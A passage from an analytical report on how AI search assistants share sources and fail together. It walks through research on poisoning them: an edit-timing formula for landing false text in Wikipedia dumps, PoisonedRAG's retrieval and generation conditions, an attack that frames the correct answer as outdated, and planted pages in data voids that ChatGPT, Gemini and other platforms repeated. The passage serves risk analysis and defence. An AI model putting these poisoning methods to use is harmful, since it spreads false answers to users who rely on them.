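On about two-thirds of questions, the two models would have no citations in common even though they had received identical material. Real assistants don't cite at random, however. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20, so two assistants with the same ranked list would cite the same pages more often than this calculation implies. The calculation still shows how much information is lost between retrieval and citation. Where an interface provides the list of retrieved pages, as OpenAI's did in this study, analysts should compare those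 lists.

#### Different sites with one origin

Two assistants can cite different domains that carry the same text. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the second most cited site was PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles. It holds copies of papers from publishers such as MDPI and Frontiers, whose own sites were also in the top 25. If one assistant cites a paper at the publisher's site and another cites the archived copy, their domain overlap is zero, but an error in the paper can affect both.

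AI-generated pages could create a similar problem on a larger scale. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for pages cited by Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true rates may be higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

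AI-generated pages matter for a fault tree because pages on unrelated sites may come from the same model, or from a model's paraphrases of the same source, and so repeat one mistake in different words. AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong, and the audit did not check their accuracy. Nearly all of them were on rarely cited sites, and only 2.9% came from the 25 most cited domains, so a check limited to popular sites would miss most of them.

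Counting sources by web address can also hide a common owner. Allaham and Diakopoulos list the climate, pollution, lifestyle, energy and news sections of sustainability-directory.com as five separate domains. Together they supplied 99 cited pages, all classed as AI-generated, more than any single domain on the list. On environmental questions, both ChatGPT and Gemini cited the climate section more often than any other AI-generated source. An analyst should group addresses by owner before calculating overlap, and compare the text of pages that support the same claim.

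#### Averages that hide the dangerous questions

An average over many questions can hide a few on which overlap is total. Suppose two assistants answer 100 questions about medicines. On 95 of them, sources are plentiful and the average overlap is 0.05. The other five concern rare medicines, each described by only one page, so both assistants cite that page and the overlap is 1. Topics like these, on which little or no reliable material exists, are called data voids. The average over all 100 questions is just under 0.10, which looks reassuring, but a mistake on any of the five pages would probably mislead both assistants.

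There is modest direct evidence that AI systems' sources overlap more when there are fewer sources to choose from. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared 108 questions about famous brands with 108 about less familiar ones. For three of the four systems, overlap with Google was three to four percentage points higher on the less familiar brands, and overlap between the AI systems rose by about one point. They attribute this to a narrower choice of specialist reviews and discussion threads. But their less familiar brands included the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex, which people have written a great deal about. The experiment did not test topics covered by only one or two pages.

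Overlap can be lower where there is less material to cite. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated queries on Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search tool. For large communities, 41.8% of repeated pairs drew on exactly the same posts, compared with 24.6% for small communities. Pairs tended to draw on either the same posts or very different ones, so the average overlap described few of them. Analysts should therefore look at the distribution of overlap, and measure it separately on the subjects where a shared error would do the most harm.

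#### Shared sources and shared answers

Assistants whose sources overlap heavily may not fail together. Two assistants that cite the same page are both likely to be right if the page is correct, and they may treat it differently if it is false. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that runs of the same engine with more source domains in common had only slightly more similar answers, with correlations of 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.10 for Perplexity. When two ChatGPT runs used the same search query, the similarity of their ranked answers averaged 0.82 on a scale up to 1 if they cited the same domains, and 0.77 if they cited different ones.

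The study asked ordinary questions that call for a list, and many sources may support similar answers to such questions. It did not check whether the answers were right. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that a false page would be harmless, but it means that nobody can convert an overlap of 0.2, for example, into a 20% chance that two assistants will be wrong together.

### Choosing a measure

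The right measure depends on what the analyst has to decide.

| Decision | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would one outage stop both assistants? | The supplier inventory, since citation overlap cannot answer this | Known suppliers of each assistant |
| Which shared site needs watching first? | How many assistants cite it, and its share of each one's citations | Other sites, grouped by owner |
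| Can two assistants check each other on a subject? | Share of questions on that subject for which both retrieve the same page or a copy | Two runs of each assistant |
| Can a fact-checker find evidence that the answer did not use? | Containment, the share of the answer's pages that the checker also retrieves | Other checkers on the same answers |
| Has a change of search service altered the sources? | Engine penalty between the old and new versions | Zero, the value for an ordinary rerun |
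| What probability belongs in the fault tree? | How often both assistants are wrong on the same question | The product of their separate error rates |

Top-k concentration is most useful for the second decision because it shows what share of citations would be covered by monitoring a short list of domains. In the May 2026 audit, Perplexity's 25 most cited domains received 31.6% of its citations, while Copilot's received 15.6%. Monitoring each assistant's top 25 domains would therefore cover about twice the share of citations for Perplexity as for Copilot, but would still miss about two-thirds of Perplexity's citations.

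One run per assistant is too few to find a shared page reliably. Suppose a page appears independently in a fifth of assistant A's runs and a fifth of assistant B's. If each assistant is run once, the page will appear in both runs only 4% of the time. With eight runs of each, the chance that it appears at least once for both assistants is (1 − 0.8⁸)², or about 69%. Pooling the runs shows which pages both assistants can reach, but the 4% is the better estimate of how often both would retrieve the page when a user asks each of them once. The analyst should therefore record both figures.

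The measurements also need dates, because the pages an assistant cites can change within weeks. Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited each page of a website in different fortnights. Citation rates in fortnights two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation between pages, while those in fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14%. A list of pages that two assistants both cited in the spring could be largely out of date by the summer, even if neither assistant had changed its search service.

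## Wikipedia and its copies as a shared source

Wikipedia is a likely shared source because it covers almost every subject and anyone may copy it for free. Its text reaches assistants by several routes, and only some of them leave a citation. The route also determines how soon a correction on Wikipedia changes an assistant's answers.

### Routes from Wikipedia to an answer

An assistant looking up the pharmacist's medicine may find the Wikipedia article through a web search, then read the live page or a stored copy. It may also use a paid data feed from Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. Microsoft and Perplexity therefore share a supplier, but the list doesn't show whether Copilot and Perplexity's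 assistant retrieve Wikipedia through the feed.

As a third route, a developer can download a copy of the whole encyclopedia and turn it into a private index. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes these copies monthly. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers Wikipedia packaged for machine learning on Hugging Face and Kaggle, two sites where developers share data. The Kaggle version covers English and French and was updated in May 2026, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot*.

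Other organisations host copies, called mirrors, on their own servers, and these can become outdated. One university's mirror of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page shows the current monthly schedule for new copies, while another mirror still has an old version that lists them as "usually twice a month". Unofficial copies also appear in web searches. For example, one issue of Wikipedia's Tech news (2026), a newsletter for editors, appears on an unrelated site whose address suggests video games.

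Finally, developers train models on Wikipedia. It made up over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much broader collection of training text.

| Route | When a correction arrives |
|---|---|
| Live page, through the assistant's cache | From about 30 minutes to more than a day, in the caching tests by Chen and colleagues on new websites |
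| Extract from a search index | When the index next collects the page |
| Paid feed | On the next request, within an hour, or as the edit happens, depending on the version |
| Monthly download | Up to a month, plus the time the developer takes to load the new copy |
| Hugging Face copy | When Wikimedia Enterprise next republishes it |
| Mirror site | When its owner updates it, which may be never |
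| Model's memory | When the developer trains a model on a corrected copy |

Until an editor notices a wrong dose in a Wikipedia article, assistants can repeat it whether they use Wikipedia itself or a copy. Two assistants that use different versions may therefore give the same wrong dose at first, then disagree once the correction has reached one of them.

### How often assistants cite Wikipedia

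Wikipedia was ChatGPT's most cited domain in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but it received only 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations. ChatGPT averaged 12.6 citations per question, so it cited Wikipedia about 48 times across 120 questions. Wikipedia therefore appeared in about 40% of the answers if none cited it more than once, and in fewer otherwise. ChatGPT probably used Wikipedia in many answers but depended on it little in each, since it usually cited many other sources alongside it.

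For other assistants, Wikipedia's share of citations can be no higher than the most cited site's. Perplexity cited YouTube most, at 3.7%, and DeepSeek cited the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall most, at 3.1% counted together. The limit is much less informative for Baidu's Wenxin, whose top site received 20.0%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that English Wikipedia was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity combined, with 1,189 citations, or 3.6% of the total. They also report a figure of 15.2%, which is Wikipedia's share of citations to the 25 most cited domains. The two figures are consistent, since those 25 domains received 23.8% of all citations, and 15.2% of 23.8% is 3.6%.

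The two studies differ on how many assistants favour Wikipedia. Reddit came first on Google AI and Grok in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Their product questions may explain this, because an encyclopedia is less useful for those than for the subjects Allaham and Diakopoulos chose. ChatGPT also cited far more pages than the other three assistants in the second study, so it had the most influence on the combined figure. Neither study's citation share includes Wikipedia text that reached an assistant through a mirror or the model's memory.

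### How long an error lasts

An error can enter Wikipedia through vandalism, a misread source or a figure that has gone out of date. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how long bad edits last. They collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by phrases editors often use when undoing a change. They assumed each reversion undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between the two.

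About half of the reverted edits lasted less than five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. The slow cases raise the average considerably. Carlini and colleagues put it at 2.5 hours, but cite earlier research that found an average of a few minutes.

These figures include only edits that somebody reverted, so they omit errors that no editor has noticed. A dose changed from 20 mg to 40 mg is harder to spot than insults or nonsense, so it could last much longer than typical vandalism. The measured times may also be too short because an editor sometimes has to undo damage from several edits back.

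A copy of the site made at a random moment is unlikely to include a brief error. If the wrong dose is online for five minutes, an hourly copy has a 1 in 12 chance of including it, and a monthly copy has a chance of about 1 in 8,600. But an hourly copy that includes the error keeps it for an hour, and a monthly copy keeps it for a month. Multiplying the chance by the duration gives an average exposure of five minutes in both cases. Copying less often therefore makes the failure rarer but longer. This holds only if the error's timing is unrelated to the copying schedule.

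### Edits timed to a scheduled copy

Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could choose the timing. In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, at a steady pace, for nearly a day. The foundation published the start time, so an attacker could predict when the programs would reach a particular article:

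predicted time = start of this copy + (time the last copy reached the article − start of the last copy)

The attacker could estimate when the last copy reached the article by checking which edits that copy contained. Carlini and colleagues calculated that predictions based on this estimate would let the attacker edit the article within about an hour of the next copying, on average. Even if an editor removed the false text soon afterwards, the new copy would still contain it.

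Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tried once per article could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a copy. The estimate accounts for the risk that an edit is made too late to be copied or is removed before the copying begins. They made no edits themselves, and they used hindsight to choose how far ahead of the copying to edit.

They also acknowledge that account blocks and limits on editing speed would probably prevent an attack on that scale. Someone changing only one medicine's dose would be less likely to run into those limits, and could try again if the edit was reverted. The 6.5% figure is therefore probably too high for a mass attack and may be too low for a determined attack on a single article.

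Carlini and colleagues found 22 non-English Wikipedias that were easier to poison than the English one. Across the languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when an article will be copied.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of them if the copying took 24 hours. They also proposed holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. About 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually revert would be gone by then, compared with 50% after five minutes.

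The copying process has since changed, apparently for other reasons. The foundation dropped the mid-month copy in January 2026, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a record in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. To make the service more reliable, it also introduced new files generated from a central data table, as another Phabricator record, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), describes. Copying from a table may remove the predictable article-by-article timing. But the old system still produces one widely used file of current articles, so the attack may still work on that file. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a false edit that gets through stays in the latest copy for longer.

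Accidents can also damage a copy for everyone who downloads it. OloffTheMeta (2025) reported in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* that one file in the September 2025 copy of English Wikipedia was about three times its normal size. A staff member suspected that a job had crashed and restarted several times, adding the same material to an unfinished file each time. The files listing checksums, the short codes people use to check a download for damage, were also faulty.

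### When three agreeing pages are one source

Circular sourcing occurs when a page repeats an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites that page as evidence for the claim. The pharmacist's medicine could acquire a well-referenced false dose in four steps:

1. In March, an editor adds a maximum daily dose of 40 mg to the Wikipedia article without a source. The correct figure is 20 mg.
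2. In April, a health website copies the 40 mg figure and doesn't mention Wikipedia.
3. In May, a second editor notices that the claim has no reference and adds the health website as its source.
4. In June, a mirror site copies the Wikipedia article, including the new reference.

An assistant that searches in July may find three pages on three domains that all give 40 mg, two of them citing the third. If the pages were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But all three depend on the March edit, so if that edit had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three pages are wrong is also 1 in 100.

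The loop also makes the error harder to remove. An editor who corrects the dose has to dispute a reference, and someone who finds the health website later may restore the 40 mg in good faith. Wikipedia now prompts new editors to add a citation before they publish, according to Wikipedia's Tech news. The prompt should reduce unsourced claims, but it won't help if the cited page took its figure from Wikipedia.

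Publishing many pages from one origin is also cheap. Liu and colleagues invented a research topic and paid a marketing vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about it on five platforms. Anyone who counted web addresses would have found 13 sources for the topic.

### The case for relying on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's errors are unusually easy to investigate because it publishes every edit with its exact time. Carlini and colleagues could not have measured reversion times without this record. In the four-step example, the page history would show that the 40 mg claim appeared a month before its supposed source. The health website may have no public history, so an analyst could mistake the absence of visible corrections for accuracy.

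Wikipedia also seems to contain relatively little machine-written text. The detector that Allaham and Diakopoulos used flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages (1.3%), compared with about 16% of all the pages it checked. So Wikipedia is less likely than many cited sites to pass on a model's mistake.

Wikipedia's editors watch some articles more closely than others. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators, and the page on a rarely prescribed medicine may well be one of those less active articles. Correcting the live page quickly also does little to help an assistant that relies on last month's copy.

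Excluding Wikipedia would probably be a mistake for most assistants. Its replacements could be less accurate, and some would have copied their facts from it anyway. It is better to keep Wikipedia and count it and everything derived from it as one source.

### Checks for a widely shared reference site

The same checks apply to Wikipedia, a medicines database or any other reference site that several assistants use:

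1. **Find the route and the date.** For each assistant, ask the supplier whether it uses the live site, a feed or a stored copy. Record the date of any stored copy, and ask separately about the model's training data.
2. **Count answers as well as citations.** Measure how many answers on the subjects that matter cite the site, and how many of those have no other independent source.
3. **Time a real correction.** Choose an error that the site has recently fixed, then ask each assistant about it every few hours until the answer changes. Repeat the test with search turned off to see whether the old claim remains in the model's memory. Nobody needs to plant an error for this test, and Carlini and colleagues considered doing so on Wikipedia unethical.
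4. **Trace agreeing pages to their origin.** Find the earliest appearance of the claim and compare it with the date of each source cited for it. Shared wording or a shared unusual mistake is a warning sign. If the origin remains unclear, don't count the pages as independent.
5. **Check how the site handles errors on the relevant pages.** Look at how often people edit them and how long past errors lasted, in every language the assistants use. For a site without a public history, ask the publisher for its correction log, and record the error lifetime as unknown if there isn't one.
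6. **Inspect stored copies before loading them.** Compare the file's size with the previous copy and its checksum with the published one. Wikimedia's new files come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A matching checksum shows that the download is intact, but a false edit that was in the original file will pass. To catch those, look up the important articles in the live page history and check whether editors have since reverted any changes made shortly before the copy.

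## How one planted page misleads several assistants

Assistants pick up an honest mistake on Wikipedia by chance, but someone who wants them to give a false answer has to plant a page that their searches will return and their models will repeat. Security researchers call such a page a poisoned document, whether the attacker writes a new page or alters an existing one. Early experiments placed these documents in private collections, and more recent ones have used the live web. Most experiments measured each assistant separately, so evidence on whether assistants fail together often has to come from comparing results topic by topic.

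### The conditions a poisoned document must meet

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the document when someone asks the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. The attack fails if either condition fails, so the chance of success is

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer given retrieved).

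In the attacked systems, a program called a retriever turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever scores each text by its similarity to the question and passes the best matches, five in the main tests, to the model. A poisoned text therefore competes only with the texts closest to the question, however large the collection is.

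The main test used 100 factual questions with short answers and a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The attacker could add five texts per question but could not read the collection or query the model. Zou and colleagues compared texts that met both conditions with texts designed to meet only one.

| Planted texts | Share of the five retrieved places they took | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
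|---|---|---|
| Matched the question but made no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Made the false claim but ignored retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Did both | 96% | 97% |

The attack's 97% success rate is less surprising given that the system retrieved only five texts. The attacker planted five among 2.7 million, and they took nearly every place in the results. The model usually had little or nothing else to read, so the experiment mostly shows what happens when almost all the evidence is false. It also used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

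Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that the method works only when false texts outnumber correct ones. They checked 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five retrieved texts were relevant. Five planted texts would easily outnumber the relevant ones.

Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker only one text per question, which leaves the other four places to genuine material. To compete with that material, the attacker's text presents the correct answer as out of date, because models tend to favour information that looks recent. They report that this single text succeeded more often than earlier attacks on three sets of questions.

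They also designed a version that changes the answers to related questions. It is more relevant to web assistants, which rewrite a question before they search and may never send the wording the attacker expected.

Both studies put the false text directly into the collection. On the open web, a search service must find the page, store it and rank it highly enough for an assistant to receive it. The results are therefore better evidence of what models do with a false document than of how often they receive one.

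### Why the same document works on different models

Zou and colleagues tested eight models from several developers, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA-2. The attacker's answer appeared in responses to 88% to 97% of the questions. The planted texts made up the same share of the retrieved texts for every model, because retrieval finishes before the model receives any text. Changing the model therefore doesn't prevent planted texts from being retrieved.

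It may do little about the generation condition either. Developers build retrieval-augmented assistants to answer from the documents they retrieve, even when those documents contradict the model's memory, since the documents may be newer. A poisoned document that reads like ordinary evidence exploits this shared design. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write their poisoned texts, and PaLM 2 repeated the false answers as often as GPT-4 did.

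The eight results also give a minimum for how often all the models failed together. Out of 100 questions, the models avoided the attacker's answer on 3, 8, 3, 3, 5, 12, 5 and 9, or 48 in total. If all eight faced the same 100 questions, as the design suggests, then they all gave the same false answer on at least 52 of them. The true number is probably higher, because it would be exactly 52 only if no two models avoided the attacker's answer on the same question.

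Using different models can still reduce joint failure somewhat. As an invented example, suppose a search returns the pharmacist's false page half the time, and each of two models repeats the wrong dose 60% of the times it reads the page. Each assistant is then wrong 30% of the time. If both always receive the same results but their models err independently, both are wrong 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% of the time. If their searches are also independent, the figure falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9%. A buyer who changes only the model therefore gets only part of the benefit of redundancy.

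### Data voids

A poisoned document is retrieved most easily in a data void, where it has few or no competitors. Two indexes may rank pages by different rules, but if only one page mentions a term, both will put that page first once they have collected it. Using separate search services therefore gives less protection in a data void than elsewhere.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this on the live web. They worked from five kinds of data void that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described for ordinary search engines. They invented 56 topics, checked that little or nothing existed about them, and published one page on each.

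| Kind of void | How it arises | Example from the experiment | Odds of success, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reliable reports exist | Small aircraft at an air show are always red | 3.57 |
| New term | Somebody coins a phrase that no other page uses | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 1.19 |
| Outdated term | Publishers stop writing about an old phrase | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, given a new meaning | 1.10 |
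| Fragmented concept | A new name separates an idea from what people have written about it | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 0.74 |
| Problematic query | The question assumes something that reliable sources have never addressed | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 0.29 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, adjusted for other features of the experiment. Only breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average. The pharmacist could easily encounter breaking news. On the day a regulator withdraws a medicine, a page giving an invented reason for the withdrawal might have very little competition.

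### One page and three assistants

Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. They collected all 504 answers 25 days after publishing the pages. As a check, they had put 23 of the questions to ChatGPT before publication. It denied the claim in 17 cases and connected it to an existing idea in the other 6.

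After publication, the planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page, 5 used its content without a citation, and 7 only listed its address. The 31% therefore counts every answer the page reached, whether or not the answer endorsed it. Among the 149 answers that cited or used the page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, presented invented material without any warning.

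The kind of website made the largest difference:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site that they did not submit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the assistants, and could rule out differences that doubled or halved the odds relative to the average. But the table suggests that the assistants differ in how they treat new sites. Gemini rarely used pages from these sites, while ChatGPT used them about as often as pages from the established one. The study did not test that pattern separately, and each cell in the table covers at most about 20 pages. If the pattern is real, a false page is more likely to reach all three assistants if it is on an established site,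 and more likely to leave them in disagreement if it is on a new one.

Writing style mattered much less. There was no large difference in success between pages with the features that marketers use to attract citations from AI systems and pages without them.

The wording of the question had a modest effect. The planted page appeared in 38% to 39% of answers when the question contained more of the page's phrases, compared with 29% to 32% for neutral questions. People who have heard the same rumour may well use the same phrases, which would also make their assistants' searches more alike.

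All the questions mentioned the invented topic. A parent who asks about a made-up supplement by name may get the planted page, but one who asks which supplements are safe for children probably won't. The 31% therefore applies only to people who have already heard of the topic and decided to look it up.

#### Pages that reached all three

At least seven of the study's 56 pages were cited by all three assistants. The study does not report this overlap directly, but it follows from the results for individual pages. Each page could be cited in nine answers, three from each assistant, and seven pages were cited in at least seven of their nine. Two assistants could account for only six of those citations. One of the seven pages, which claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were a form of political branding, was cited in all nine answers.

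Seven is more than chance would produce. Without the new sites that Google had not been told about, 41 pages remained, and answers cited them 39% of the time. If every answer were an independent draw at that rate, only about one page would reach seven citations on average. Answers from the same assistant are not really independent, however. If each assistant always treated the three tones alike, but the assistants were independent, two or three pages would reach seven on average.

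In the study's statistical model, about 37% of the variation that remained after accounting for the assistant, tone, kind of void, subject, website and writing style came from differences between topics. Some pages were much more likely than others to appear, whichever assistant someone asked. Squaring the 31% to get a joint rate of about 10% for two assistants treats all pages as equally dangerous and underestimates the risk from the worst ones.

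These numbers are small, and the results change from day to day. In the last two daily runs, each assistant treated 82% to 86% of the pages the same way on both days.

### Invented topics on ten platforms

Liu and colleagues tested more assistants, but with more than one planted page per topic. They invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks and published an article about it on each of nine websites that the ten AI search platforms often cited. Eight of the ten platforms cited at least one of the articles within seven days. They may not have read the same article, so the shared cause here is the single author behind all nine.

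Each article contained invented names and figures, so the researchers could see whether an answer had taken anything from it. The next table covers each platform's answers from the day it first cited an article.

| Platform | Answers | Cited an article | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
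| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

All the platforms except DeepSeek and Qwen cited the planted articles, but only six of the ten repeated invented details after their first citation. An answer can cite a planted article while doubting it, or repeat the false idea without any of the details the researchers were tracking.

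Doubao cited one of the articles on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. Someone who compared Doubao with ChatGPT on the second day might have seen them disagree, but a week later might have found both repeating the same made-up claim. The researchers deleted the articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing them four days later. In a separate test, Doubao cited one of the posts from the $14 marketing purchase within an hour of its delivery.

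Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ten new topics. They published three posts on each and asked every platform three questions a day for a week.

| Invented topic | Platforms that cited a post | Platforms that repeated an invented detail | Share of all answers with a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home device | 3 | 3 | 17% |
| Television show | 6 | 4 | 24% |
| Snack shop | 7 | 7 | 48% |
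| Toy | 4 | 3 | 18% |
| Theme park | 5 | 5 | 28% |
| Storage box | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Photography project | 8 | 8 | 56% |
| Soya milk shop | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| Bookstore | 5 | 4 | 32% |
| Abstract concept | 6 | 6 | 35% |

On average, 4.5 of the ten platforms repeated details of a topic, but the number ranged from none to eight even though the researchers treated every topic the same way. The platforms seem to have misread the storage box's name and searched for something else, which protected all ten. Nothing similar protected them on the photography project. Because the same platforms answered about the same topics, an analyst can use this spread to estimate how strongly their failures are correlated.

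The experiments are a limited guide to more serious subjects. Liu and colleagues avoided medicine, finance and politics for ethical reasons, and platforms may handle those more carefully. The researchers also invented nearly all the topics, so most questions had no true answer for the platforms to find.

### The hot-dog contest

In February 2026, a BBC reporter published a story online about a made-up hot-dog contest. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the story, but Claude did not.

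The result may reflect a difference in search services, since tests and press reports link ChatGPT to Google's results, while Claude uses Brave. If Brave had not collected the page, or had ranked it too low, Claude would not have seen the false story. But Claude might also have found the page and rejected it. A tester could distinguish these explanations by giving Claude the page directly and asking the question again. If Claude then repeated the story, its search results had protected it, and that protection could disappear as soon as Brave indexed a similar page.

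One invented story is too little evidence to rank assistants. Google's tools share a company and probably an index, so their failures should not be counted as independent.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of alleged planting involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Many people took this as evidence that Russia was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false stories.

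According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids rather than to the flooding of the web. On this account, the chatbots used those sites because they found little else on the question.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the number of pages the network publishes matters, chatbots should repeat its claims even on subjects that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly. If data voids are responsible, the claims should appear in chatbots' answers mainly where reliable coverage is thin, and a single page might be enough to put them there. A fair test would keep the claim the same and vary the number of reliable pages about it, which is hard to do on the live web.

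The planting experiments give each side some support. Guerra and colleagues needed only one page per topic, so flooding is unnecessary in a data void. But publishing more pages may help. When Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles on one website, citations rose from 24 for a single article to 128 for twenty. They used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so some of the increase may have come from the topics.

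Both explanations can be true. A propagandist can look for a data void, or create one by coining a phrase, and then fill it. Deliberate planting would explain why the false page exists, and the void would explain why chatbots use it. The difference matters mostly for the remedy. Blocking one network of sites leaves the void open for the next network, while a reliable page on the subject competes with every site that tries to fill it.

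NewsGuard's 33% is an average, so it cannot show how often the chatbots failed together. The useful figure for a fault tree is the number of chatbots that repeated each claim. Liu and colleagues reported this kind of count for their ten topics.

The 33% also comes from questions about claims that NewsGuard already knew were false and circulating, so a risk analysis should not use it as the error rate for ordinary news questions.

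### What limits joint failure

#### Competing material

Along with the invented protocol, Liu and colleagues planted articles on the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Only three of the ten platforms cited these articles. From the first citation onwards, 3.5% of answers repeated an invented detail, compared with 32% for the protocol. Older pages probably made up most of the retrieved pages, or gave the models other evidence to use.

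Competition does not explain everything, however. A third set of articles described an invented keyboard, which had no earlier coverage. Again, only three platforms cited the articles, and 4.7% of answers repeated a detail from them. Shoppers' questions may have brought up pages about real keyboards, or the platforms may treat product claims differently. Liu and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of existing coverage, topic and question type.

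Competing pages also have to address the exact point in dispute. There may be hundreds of pages on the pharmacist's medicine, but if only one gives a maximum dose for patients with kidney disease, that dose is still in a data void. Counting search results for the medicine's name would not reveal this gap.

#### Differences between platforms

DeepSeek cited none of the posts on the ten new topics, although it cites public websites as often as some of the other platforms do. A platform's behavior can differ greatly from one topic to another, so this result alone is not enough reason for a buyer to pair DeepSeek with an assistant that did cite the posts. For example, Qwen never cited the invented protocol in 15 days of testing, but it cited the articles on programmers and keyboards on the first day.

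Platforms also differ in the websites they draw on. In five pairs of matched articles about little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a website the platforms often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site always appeared first. No platform used one of the other sites until it had 20 articles, and another still had no citations a week after 40 were put there. A false page can therefore reach several assistants within days if it is on a site that many platforms cite, but it may reach none if it is on an obscure site.

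#### Caution in the model

A model can receive a false page and still not repeat its claims, or repeat them with a warning. Guerra and colleagues found that planted pages succeeded least often on questions that assumed a conspiracy. They suggest, but did not test, that such questions may trigger the models' safeguards.

However, they found that only 41% of the answers that cited or used the planted page warned about it when the question was sceptical, and 16% when the question was neutral. For sceptical questions, the rate was 54% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. Most people ask neutral questions, which is when an assistant is least likely to say that its only source is one unknown page.

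A program that compares two assistants' answers can also lose their warnings. If it extracts only the dose from each answer, two answers that both read "one website gives 40 mg, but no other source confirms it" will look like agreement on 40 mg. The program should record such a warning as a failure to confirm the dose.

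## Fact-checkers that search the same web

An organisation worried about planted pages can add a fact-checking layer, a tool or second model that tests each of the assistant's answers before or after the user sees it. These layers differ mainly in what they compare the answer with. Suppose the assistant repeats a false page's claim that the maximum daily dose of the pharmacist's medicine is 40 mg, when it is actually 20 mg.

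| Fact-checking layer | Compares the answer with | When it catches the 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | The documents the assistant retrieved | Almost never, because the answer matches the page |
| Checker that searches | The results of its own search | When it finds a page with the correct dose and believes it |
| Reviewer that doesn't search | What a second model remembers | When that model learned the correct dose in training |

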